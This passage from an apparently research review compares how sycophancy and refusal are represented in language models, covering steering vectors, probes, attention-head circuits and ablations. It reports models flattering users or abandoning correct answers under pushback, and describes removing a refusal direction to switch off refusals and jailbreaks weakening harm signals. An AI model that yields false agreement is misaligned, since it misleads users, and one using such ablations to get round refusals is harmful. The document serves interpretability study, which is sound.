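These averages include layers where steering has little effect. A layer met the test for selective control if steering changed the matching behaviour by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour. Between 11% and 63% of layers met this test, depending on the model and the vector.

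The separation was less clean on harder material. On questions about common misconceptions, steering with the false-agreement vector changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, while steering with the genuine-agreement vector changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other. In five-turn conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, the false-agreement vector made Qwen3-30B stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector.

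These results are good evidence that praise and agreement are separate. They are weaker evidence for a mechanism specific to false agreement, because two general signals, one for agreement with the user and one for whether the answer is true, could produce the same pattern. If each signal is one coordinate, both kinds of agreement are (1, 0) in early layers, before the model represents whether the answer is true, and their cosine is 1. Later, false agreement is (1, −1), genuine agreement is (1, 1), and their cosine is 0. When the user is wrong, both parts of the false-agreement vector push the model toward the user's answer. When the user is right, the two parts roughly cancel, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Steering would then look selective even without a dedicated sycophancy signal.

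The main experiment also doesn't show how well steering reduces sycophancy. Because the models could answer the questions correctly, they almost never agreed with a false claim without steering, so steering could only make them more sycophantic. This is comparable to steering a model to refuse harmless requests. Stopping a behaviour that the model already shows is a harder test, which this experiment doesn't include.

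Earlier researchers steered sycophancy with a single vector, but this is not evidence that sycophancy has a single mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference in means taken over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so adding it can shift all of those behaviours at once.

### Facts, opinions and motives

Sycophantic agreement also differs between facts and opinions, at least in some models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which an assistant either corrects a user's false claim or declines to take sides on an opinion, and the user then objects. They collected replies that gave in and replies that didn't, and used them to make one vector for facts and one for opinions.

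In Gemma-3-12B the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B the cosine similarity was −0.11. Over the range of strengths tested, the matching vector moved factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy by 59. When Baez and colleagues swapped the vectors, factual sycophancy moved by only 11 points and opinion sycophancy by only 19.

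Probes showed the same pattern. In Gemma, a probe trained on factual sycophancy also detected opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. In Llama, the AUROC was 0.61. Separate vectors also reduced sycophancy in Llama more than a single combined vector did. The lowest rates Baez and colleagues reached while the replies remained usable were 9% for facts and 7% for opinions with separate vectors, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector.

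The cosine similarity between a single refusal direction and a single sycophancy direction may therefore be meaningful in Gemma, but in Llama it will depend on the kind of sycophancy. The difference between the models could come partly from the data, since each model supplied its own replies and the factual and opinion conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and put each character in the same 948 situations. To isolate the effect of the character, they subtracted the model's activations in the same situation with no character assigned. From layer 14 on, a probe distinguished the three characters perfectly, while a language model judging only the written replies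 identified the condition 57.8% of the time.

Perfect separation is unsurprising when the prompts describe different characters, so Jain and colleagues also used situations that suggested each motive without naming a character. A probe still reached 96.7% at layer 18, though they acknowledge that it may be detecting patterns in the wording of the situations. The three motives also shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components, so they are less sharply separated than praise and agreement.

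Their study comes closest to testing whether a sycophancy direction is both sufficient and necessary. Adding eight directions to the model in its neutral state reproduced 86% of the shift for warmth, 98% for approval and 40% for conflict avoidance. To test necessity, they removed the directions while the model was playing a character, and measured the change in its next-token probabilities as

(KL_removed − KL_random) / (KL_zeroed − KL_random),

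where KL_random is the change from removing random directions and KL_zeroed the change from setting the whole layer to zero. The result was below 0.07 for every motive. The directions could produce most of the behaviour for two of the motives, but the model barely needed them.

The tests behind this apparent contrast with refusal are not equivalent. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, whereas Jain and colleagues ablated their direction at one layer and only at the last token. Later layers could recover the information from earlier tokens, where the instruction to play the character was still intact. Refusal might also survive such a limited ablation.

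### Agreement with users who are right

A vector that makes a model agree less in general would also reduce sycophancy scores. To detect this, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presents both sides of each topic. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs might just prefer cats. If it also agrees that dogs are better than cats, it is probably deferring to the user. On factual topics, one side is correct, so the model should still agree with that side after steering.

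Buchan asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer as a friend having a casual conversation, computed the difference in mean activations between agreeing and disagreeing at layer 8, and used this vector to steer the model toward disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round. The vector therefore reduces agreement in general, but reduces sycophantic agreement much more.

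Both groups began with agreement above 90%, so a higher starting rate does not explain why agreement fell further on the sycophantic topics. But differences in the model's confidence might explain it, even though the starting rates were similar. Buchan sampled 20 replies per statement, too few to distinguish a 97% chance of agreeing from a 99.99% chance. If steering lowered the log-odds of agreement by 4 in both cases, the first would fall to 37% and the second only to 99.5%.

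The activations did distinguish the two kinds of agreement. At layer 8, the main directions of variation for the two kinds overlapped less than those of randomly chosen groups, but the steering vector aligned almost equally with both. Buchan concludes that even when a distinction can be read from the residual stream, this kind of steering may not be able to act on it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found more selective control, possibly because they used a different contrast. Their false-agreement vector separates false agreement from other responses, including genuine agreement, so it can contain information about truth. Buchan's vector separates agreement from disagreement over a mixture of facts and opinions. In the two-coordinate example, it would be close to a pure agreement vector, (1, 0), which affects false and genuine agreement alike. The layer may also matter, because layer 8 is in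 the range where Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement almost indistinguishable in Qwen3-30B.

The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. Without the instruction to act as a friend, Llama agreed with only 5% of the statements on the same sycophantic topics. The vector still reduced agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, whereas with the friendly prompt the same strength reduced it by only 3%. Using this vector in an ordinary assistant might therefore have little benefit and a larger side effect.

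### Giving in to pushback

Researchers have had particular trouble controlling whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the residual stream, the feed-forward blocks and the individual attention heads of two small models, then steered the models along each probe's direction. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after an objection.

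| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction in feed-forward blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Steering a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, was the only method that clearly beat steering in a random direction. In Llama, steering the residual stream reduced sycophancy slightly less than steering the heads in a random direction did. The selected heads attend especially to the user's objection and the model's own concession, which may be why changing them helps. The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on one general knowledge test, but only from 52.4%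 to 51.5% on a set of science questions.

Yet the residual-stream probe in Gemma was 99.6% accurate. A probe can be this accurate without finding anything that controls the behaviour, especially when the examples include the model's second answer, as they do here. By then the activations may only reflect that the model has apologised and changed its answer. A probe is also trained to separate the examples as cleanly as possible, so it may rely on a small difference that has little influence on the output. Vennemeyer et al. and Baez et al. both steered the residual stream successfully using a difference in means, so the failure here may have more to do with the probe's direction than with the residual stream.

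Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction for truthfulness from earlier research. The steering made both the first and second answers more accurate but barely changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Giving in to pushback therefore seems to involve more than the model's representation of truth, though false agreement in a single turn may not.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a signal before the model replies. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged the answers in four ways: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal and a claim that everyone else disagreed. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. Qwen gave in most often to simple doubt, and Llama to the emotional appeal.

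They then selected questions on which the model gave in to some challenges and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activation when it resisted from its average when it gave in, which removes the effect of the topic. They then averaged these differences across questions. In a first trial with 52 cases, the resulting direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81. This is weak evidence, because the activations have 1,536 dimensions, and with so few cases a difference in means can separate almost any two groups in the data used to compute it.

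Aamir and Bin Adil guard against this in three ways. They leave out one question at a time, compute the direction from the others and test it on the one left out. They repeat the analysis with shuffled labels to find the score expected by chance. They also apply the method to a distinction that certainly exists, between prompts with and without a challenge. They decided in advance that a usable direction would need an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

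On the full data, the best score was 0.582 in Qwen, barely above the chance threshold of 0.574. In Llama it was 0.548, below the threshold of 0.581. The direction for the presence of a challenge scored 1.000 in both models, so the method can find a strong signal when there is one. Since no direction qualified, none was used for steering.

This result rules out a strong signal of the kind tested, at one position in two very small models. It doesn't show that giving in is less linear than refusal, because the contrast was much harder than the one used to find the refusal direction. The refusal direction comes from instructions that also differ in content, so in that respect it resembles the direction for the presence of a challenge. An equivalent test for refusal would use several versions of the same borderline request, some accepted and some refused, and try to predict the outcome from what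 remains after subtracting the topic.

### Rotation and scaling

Some researchers have tried other operations in place of adding a vector. Angular steering rotates the part of each activation that lies in a chosen plane. Let d be the sycophancy direction, d⊥ a direction perpendicular to it, and P the part of the activation h in the plane they span. For a target angle θ,

h′ = h − P + |P| (cos θ · d + sin θ · d⊥).

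When θ is 90 degrees, activations with coordinates (3, 4) and (−4, 3) in the plane both become (0, 5). Chen and colleagues argue that giving different activations the same angle suits a binary behaviour such as refusal but is too crude for sycophancy, where the right response depends on what the user has said.

They tested rotation on three models and three datasets and took the largest effect in each of the nine combinations. On average, rotation increased honest answers by only 2.2 percentage points and reduced sycophantic ones by 2.0. Rotating in the other direction increased sycophancy by 13.2 points. The plane evidently contains something relevant to sycophancy, but rotation mostly made the models worse.

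CAA did better, increasing honest answers by 8.2 points and reducing sycophantic ones by 13.2. But it was hard to control because stronger steering did not reliably increase the effect and sometimes reversed it. Including a few worked examples in the prompt worked slightly better than CAA, increasing honest answers by 11.7 points and reducing sycophantic ones by 13.4.

Chen and colleagues' own method scales activations instead of shifting them in one direction. They identify 100 to 150 directions along which sycophantic and honest prompts differ, then multiply that part of the activation by β² and the rest by β. Larger values of β fairly consistently produced more honest answers (rank correlation 0.92). The best settings reduced sycophancy by 15.4 points on average.

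Steering can thus both increase and reduce sycophancy, but this tells us little about the underlying mechanism. The method changes the entire activation and has no built-in direction toward honesty, and Chen and colleagues make no claim about why it works. The number of directions also does not show that sycophancy needs more dimensions than refusal, since they considered only values from 50 to 200.

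### Sceptics and judges

*Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced opinion matching using vectors that other researchers had made for an unrelated purpose. Each vector comes from a public library of roles and is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. The study compared the vectors for the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge roles with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test had 300 philosophical questions.

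The main measure was the log-odds of the answer that matched the user's opinion. On average, the three role vectors reduced it 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity between each role vector and the CAA vector was below 0.17 in magnitude. So several quite different directions can reduce this kind of sycophancy, much as several directions can control refusal.

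Steering Qwen toward scepticism did not make it reject true claims. In a small test of eight true and eight false claims, it judged all 16 correctly with the Skeptic or Judge vector. It did the same with CAA and with no steering, so the test is evidence that steering can preserve correct agreement, but not that role vectors preserve it better than CAA. With the Devil's Advocate vector, its answers to three claims were unclear.

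The effects were less specific to the steering vectors in Qwen than in Gemma. In Gemma, random vectors of the same strength as the role vectors lowered the log-odds by 0.15, compared with an average of 0.60 for the three roles. In Qwen, random vectors lowered them by 0.76, about two fifths of the average for the roles. For CAA in Qwen, random vectors produced over half of the effect. Some of the apparent reduction in sycophancy may therefore come from simply disturbing the model.

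The roles' names also did not reliably predict their effects. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. Steering toward the Scientist role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from it reduced sycophancy. If one axis ran from scepticism to accommodation in every model, these vectors should have had more consistent effects.

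### Why steering looks weaker on sycophancy

Steering results for sycophancy differ from those for refusal partly because researchers choose directions differently. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues picked the most effective of many candidate directions, but few studies of sycophancy search so widely. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used one preset layer in each model, and Genadi and colleagues chose attention heads by probe accuracy, which may not match the heads' effect on behaviour. A wider search might find better sycophancy directions, but researchers would need to test the best one on new prompts to check that it had not scored highest by chance.

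The apparent strength of an intervention can also depend on how it is scored. In Qwen, the Judge vector and CAA had similar effects on the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, lowering them by 1.70 and 1.97 respectively. But the Judge vector reduced the rate of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for CAA.

A different problem with free-text answers is that a reply can contain the correct answer while rejecting it, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus," where Mars is correct. Aamir and Bin Adil found that, compared with using a language model to judge the final answer, searching replies for the correct answer underestimated how often the models abandoned it, by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Steering can change how a model phrases its concessions, so a word search could also give a misleading measure of whether steering helped.

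Given these differences, we can't safely conclude that sycophancy is inherently harder to steer. There is stronger evidence that praise and agreement are separate, because the separation held across models and in both geometry and steering. For version (c), which requires sycophancy to be as shallow as refusal, an important ablation test is missing. None of these studies removed a sycophancy direction at every layer and token and then measured how often the model was sycophantic in its full replies.

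Such a test would need a kind of sycophancy that the model often shows without steering, such as giving in to pushback. Researchers would find the best direction on one set of questions and ablate it on another, then check whether the model still accepted valid corrections. If it kept nearly all its correct answers under pressure and still corrected its mistakes as often as before, this kind of sycophancy would depend on as few dimensions as refusal does. If ablation made the model equally less likely to change correct and incorrect answers, the direction would represent yielding in general, and sycophancy would be only one of its effects.

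## Circuits behind refusal and sycophancy

A steering vector may control a behaviour through parts of the network that are normally idle. Researchers trace circuits to find out which parts the model uses without steering.

### Control without explanation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which this happens. A version with simple numbers has three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x) on input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit stores the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

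On input 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and on input 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. Copying the coordinate along this direction from the second run into the first adds (2, 2, 0), so the units hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit makes the network behave as if its input had been 5 by activating the dormant second unit, although the copied direction plays no part in the network's normal computation.

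A check for abnormally large activations would miss such an edit, because the edit is never longer than the ordinary difference between the two activations (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). Here the edit's length is about 2.8, compared with about 5.7 for the difference between the two runs.

Different steering directions can also work through the same components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering toward or away from refusal reaches the output in three small chat models. In each model, 8% to 11% of the edges after the steering layer carried at least 85% of the effect. In two of the models, they compared a difference-in-means vector with two vectors trained for the same purpose. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90%. Each vector's circuit also carried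 the other vectors' effects, whereas random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%.

However, all three vectors acted at the same layer and controlled the same behaviour, so this isn't evidence that refusal and sycophancy directions also share a path to the output.

### Both behaviours in one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu appear to be the only researchers who have traced refusal and sycophancy in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split the computation at the layer where they measured each direction. A reconstruction circuit is a set of edges before that layer that restores the activation's coordinate along the direction after a specified corruption. A transmission circuit is a set of edges after that layer that carries a change along the direction into the model's next-token predictions.

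Alongside faithfulness, F, the share of an effect that the circuit produces by itself, they report necessity, N, the share that disappears when they corrupt only the circuit:

N = [m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)].

If m is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and −4 with the circuit ablated, N is 9/10. When N is high and F is low, the behaviour depends on both the circuit and other parts of the model.

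For refusal, they used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a direction at layer 15. On 64 new harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusing were 4.9. Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered them to −4.1, and removing it at every layer lowered them to −12.6. With the direction removed at every layer, they searched for earlier edges that would restore the layer-15 coordinate. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, was enough to restore it, with an F of 98.8% and an N of 93.9%.

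To test behaviour, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated a larger set, the 3,000 edges with the highest estimated effects. The model's refusal rate on the prompts fell from 93.8% to 20.3%. The log-odds fell from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random sets of edges hardly changed them. They then restored one number per prompt token, the coordinate along the refusal direction at layer 15 from the unablated run. This raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss.

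The later part of the computation was also fairly compact. Steering away from refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the steering could act only through a circuit of 8,000 later edges, the rate still fell to 9.4%. Steering through a random circuit of the same size had no detectable effect.

The sycophancy data came from the work on persona vectors and pairs an instruction to be sycophantic with an instruction not to be. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100. The prompt direction came from the end of the prompt at layer 15, and the response direction came from the response at layer 20. Steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in scores between the two instructions, steering with the response direction closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%.

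Steering along the response direction again acted through a compact circuit. It lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 without restrictions, and to 39.4 when limited to 2,998 later edges.

The earlier part of the computation was spread across more edges. A connected circuit for the prompt direction passed the 85% faithfulness threshold only at 16,451 edges. For the response direction, the largest circuit tested had 14,656 edges and reached 77.1% faithfulness.

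They also tested how much of the instruction's natural effect passes through the response direction. They measured the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one, in average log-probability per token. This preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the non-sycophantic one. Replacing only the coordinate along the response direction with its value from the non-sycophantic run removed 29.7% of the difference. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the full layer-20 activation removed 80.8%.

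| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction circuit at layer 15 | 699 edges (F 98.8%, N 93.9%) | 16,451 edges (F 101.3%, N 87.4%) |
| Transmission circuit for steering | 8,000 edges (F 87.1%, N 99.7%) | 2,998 edges (F 91.6%, N 99.7%) |
| Effect of changing one coordinate | Recovers 94.2% of the signal lost to ablation | Removes 29.7% of the instruction's effect |

A search for circuits running from the instruction to the output also suggests that sycophancy is spread across many edges. The average score fell from 82.0 to 27.4 when only a 9,776-edge circuit was left intact, and to 20.4 when only that circuit was ablated, so these edges are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. A circuit of 99,979 edges kept the score at 75.1, close to the normal 80.5.

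### How far the comparison goes

The contrast between 94.2% and 29.7% exaggerates the difference between refusal and sycophancy, because the two tests used different corruptions. In the refusal test, the corrupted values came from a run without the refusal direction, so restoring the coordinate was likely to undo most of the damage. In the sycophancy test, they came from a run with a different instruction, which changes much more than one coordinate. An equivalent test for refusal would replace a harmful request's refusal coordinate with the value from a matched harmless request.

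The edge counts are easier to compare at layer 15, where both searches started from the same 260,956 candidates, but they depend on the threshold. A connected sycophancy circuit of 3,403 edges had an F of 82.0%, just short of the required 85%, though its N was only 59.5%. The searches used different corruptions here too. Counts are even harder to compare for circuits that start or end at different layers.

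The results also cover only one model and one rather artificial kind of sycophancy. A model instructed to flatter may be using general instruction-following mechanisms, which could explain why the circuit is so broad. Given these limits, the study is weak evidence against version (c) of the hypothesis, which requires sycophancy to be as shallow as refusal.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not test whether refusal and sycophancy share parts. They do not report how far the two circuits overlap, or whether ablating one changes the other behaviour. Two random sets of 699 and 16,451 edges drawn from the same candidates would share about 44 edges, so an overlap of several hundred would be well above chance.

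### How a stated opinion changes the answer

Models can also be sycophantic without being told to please the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models of similar size chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. The models agreed with the opinion less often when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

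Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see when the answer changes. This method converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token probabilities, using the model's own final conversion step, to show which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the runs with and without a user's opinion looked similar until about layer 16. By about layer 19, the model favoured the user's answer when the prompt included the opinion and the correct answer when it didn't. They conclude that the opinion overrides learned knowledge in the late layers.

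When the prompt included an opinion, the model in their experiments never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. The word "override" therefore doesn't fit these results well, since it implies that the model first settles on the right answer and then abandons it. In a causal test on Llama, copying layer 32 activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction induced it. Because layer 32 is the model's last layer, the test is weak evidence about where the change begins and doesn't settle whether the model overrides an earlier answer.

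Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found an earlier step in the same model. The logit lens can miss information that is not yet in the form of an answer, so they copied activations at the last prompt token, layer by layer, and checked whether the correct answer returned. Copying began to help at around layer 12. In a comparison that swapped the labels of two options and involved no opinion, copying had no effect before layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer at layer 17.

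A few attention heads in the earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, carry the user's opinion to the last token. Later heads then retrieve the user's option instead of the correct one, so the wrong answer becomes visible late, well after the opinion heads have acted. In cases selected because the model had given in, replacing the output of just four opinion heads with their output from a run without an opinion lowered sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal involved more heads.

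Eight of the 10 most influential early heads were the same as in the original test when the user described an answer without naming it, and also when the user proposed another answer in a second turn. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Giving in to a user's doubt alone and accepting a stated opinion therefore involve partly different circuits, though both count as false agreement.

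Post-training appears to strengthen the opinion heads more than it creates them. Seven of the ten strongest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were also among the ten strongest in its base model, but the average effect of the chat model's top ten was more than twice that of the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers had almost identical effects in both models. This is good evidence that false agreement is shallow in the sense of the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least in this model.

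*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mechanism for passages that argue for a wrong answer. In Llama-3, an attention head at layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to, and a persuasive passage changes which option that is. The answer jumps from one option to another, with no gradual loss of confidence. As with a stated opinion, the passage seems to redirect the answer without erasing the model's knowledge.

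### Heads that respond to the user's error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the stronger claim that a model that agrees with a false belief has detected the error. The evidence comes from two tasks. In one, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a separate statement is true or false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's contribution to the residual stream differed between the false and true versions, so that the heads with the largest differences could be compared across tasks.

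In a model with N heads, the comparison used the top √N, rounded up, so that about one head would overlap by chance. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 were the same in both tasks. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In seven models that Pandey also told to lie, 25% to 74% of the top heads for lying were among the top heads for sycophancy. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, produced smaller overlaps that were still above chance.

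Pandey then traced the connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The effect of each connection was very similar across sycophancy, judging facts and instructed lying, with correlations above 0.97.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. But if they carry the signal that a statement is false in both tasks, silencing them should also have lowered accuracy. Either the model has other ways to judge statements in the true-or-false task, or the heads do something more specific to answering a user.

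The effect of silencing also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered sycophancy from 100% to 39%. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophancy by only 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. Pandey suggests that larger models have backup pathways. Removing a direction from the residual stream did raise sycophancy at that size. Pandey calls it the sycophancy direction, but it is the difference between wrong and right opinions, so removing it removes information about the user's error.

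Chen and colleagues object that the heads Pandey found probably reflect truthfulness rather than the influence of an opinion. This seems right, because both tasks contrast a falsehood with a truth, so any head sensitive to truth will rank highly in both. The opinion heads come from comparing prompts with and without an opinion. Sycophancy and lying therefore share a response to false statements in Pandey's experiments, and the part of the model that makes it give in may be elsewhere.

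Pandey also tested agreement on questions with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (absolute cosine below 0.14). Silencing the heads shifted Gemma-2-2B slightly toward agreement and Llama-3.3-70B slightly away from it. The same heads can thus carry different information in different tasks, so two circuits that share heads may not do the same thing.

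### Whether the error signal survives retraining

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the error direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. The change in log-odds was also larger in the newer model, at about 2.5 compared with 0.4, so its lower starting rate doesn't explain the difference. The newer model may resist users better because the error signal has more influence on its answers.

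Much else could have changed between the two releases, so Pandey also ran a controlled test. Pandey trained two smaller models with DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer corrected mistaken users and agreed with those who were right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A sham run used the same prompts but assigned the preferences at random.

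To track the error signal, Pandey trained a probe on the users' claims and tested it on separate true and false statements. After the DPO training, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes were within a margin of 0.05 set in advance, and the sham run changed the scores by no more than 0.002. Training can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy without changing this signal much. We would expect this result if training mainly adjusts a shallow control over the answer, though a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

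The claim that models know they are wrong also requires the signal to be present when they agree with the user. Pandey's main comparison averages over all the prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma-2-2B resisted most of those. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every false claim in the test set and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.85. But Qwen3-8B also scored 50% on the true-or-false task, the same as guessing, so it may have been saying yes to almost everything, whether or not a user was involved.

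In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared answers that a model had changed to match the user's opinion with answers it had kept. In chat models, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely distinguished the two, with an AUROC of 0.62 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the base models, they reached 0.74. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood did well, so the chat models represent the difference, but post-training seems to have moved their representations of sycophantic falsehoods away from those of other falsehoods.

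Pandey attributes the disagreement to the type of probe, which may pick up features specific to each task. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Pandey's probe tests whether the user's claim is false, while Ying and colleagues' probes test whether the model's own answer is false. A model could clearly represent the user's error without representing its own agreement as an ordinary false statement.

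### Recognised harm and recognised error

Similarly, a model can recognise harm and still comply. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that turn recognition into refusal. Recognising sensitive content evidently does not determine how a model responds to it. In Frank's earlier study of Chinese-language prompts, probes detected politically sensitive content with 94% to 99% accuracy in four models, yet one of the models answered mostly with propaganda and another mostly with accurate information.

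In Qwen3-8B, Frank identified a head at layer 17 that attends to the sensitive words and appears to trigger later heads, which strengthen the signal to refuse. Disabling it weakened five of the six later heads tested. However, Phi-4-mini still refused in 32 of 33 cases when Frank disabled only the corresponding head. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced the number of refusals to 8.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that many components contribute to the refusal direction. The top ten attention heads accounted for 45% of the heads' specific contribution, and the top 67 accounted for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supplied 38% of the overall signal. So a compact set of edges can still involve dozens of heads.

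The resemblance to false agreement is easiest to see stage by stage.

| Stage | Harmful request | Mistaken user |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may recognise | The request is harmful | The claim is false |
| Response if recognition controls the answer | Refusal | Correction |
| Response if it does not | Harmful compliance | Sycophantic agreement |
| What can weaken its control | A jailbreak, or a change of setting such as access to tools | The user's stated opinion or doubt |

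This arrangement pairs refusal with correcting the user and sycophancy with harmful compliance. That matches the reasoning behind version (b), in which refusal and sycophancy oppose each other.

The evidence for the two columns is stronger for harm than for false claims. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal stayed high during some jailbreaks. For false claims, the best evidence of a surviving signal comes from averages over cases in which the model often resisted, and truth probes work poorly on the sycophantic answers themselves. Wang and colleagues found no early preference for the correct answer, but this does not rule out recognition, because the logit lens only detects information in the form of an answer.

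Sycophancy and jailbreaks may also work differently. When a user states an opinion, it supplies a competing answer, which the opinion heads carry forward and later heads retrieve. A successful jailbreak doesn't have to supply a competing answer and may only keep the refusal signal weak. Sycophancy is more like a jailbreak when the user expresses doubt without offering another answer, because some heads then seem to suppress the correct one.

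### Why a similar design is not a shared circuit

Any model that assesses a prompt before answering will have some components that recognise a property of the prompt and others that act on it. Refusal and false agreement could therefore both have this arrangement without sharing any components. Finding it in both supports version (c), in which the two have a similar design, but gives little support to the versions in which they use the same components. Frank studied only harmful requests and political censorship, and warns that sycophancy may be organised differently.

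Some overlap between the refusal and sycophancy circuits would be unsurprising, since Pandey found above-chance overlap even between unrelated tasks. Multiple-choice tests could add to it, because heads that help choose a lettered answer also affect refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. If a multiple-choice study of sycophancy found the same heads, they might only be helping the model choose a letter.

Qwen3-8B would be convenient for a direct test, because Frank has traced refusal in it and Pandey has traced its response to users' errors. Using free-text answers for both behaviours, researchers could find the heads that matter for refusing harmful requests and those that matter for accepting a user's opinion, then check whether the two sets overlap more with each other than with the heads for an unrelated task. They could then disable each set and measure both behaviours, with random heads as a control.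 Cheng and colleagues' exchange of circuits would be a stricter test. If refusal and sycophancy shared a path to the output, steering one should work almost as well when it acts only through the other's circuit.

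## What happens to one behaviour when the other is steered

If refusal and sycophancy share a mechanism, steering one should also change the other. Making a model refuse less should make it less sycophantic under version (a), make it more sycophantic under version (b), and barely change its sycophancy under version (c). One benchmark includes this test. Researchers testing the opposite direction have mostly steered traits that resemble sycophancy, such as compliance, and measured refusal.

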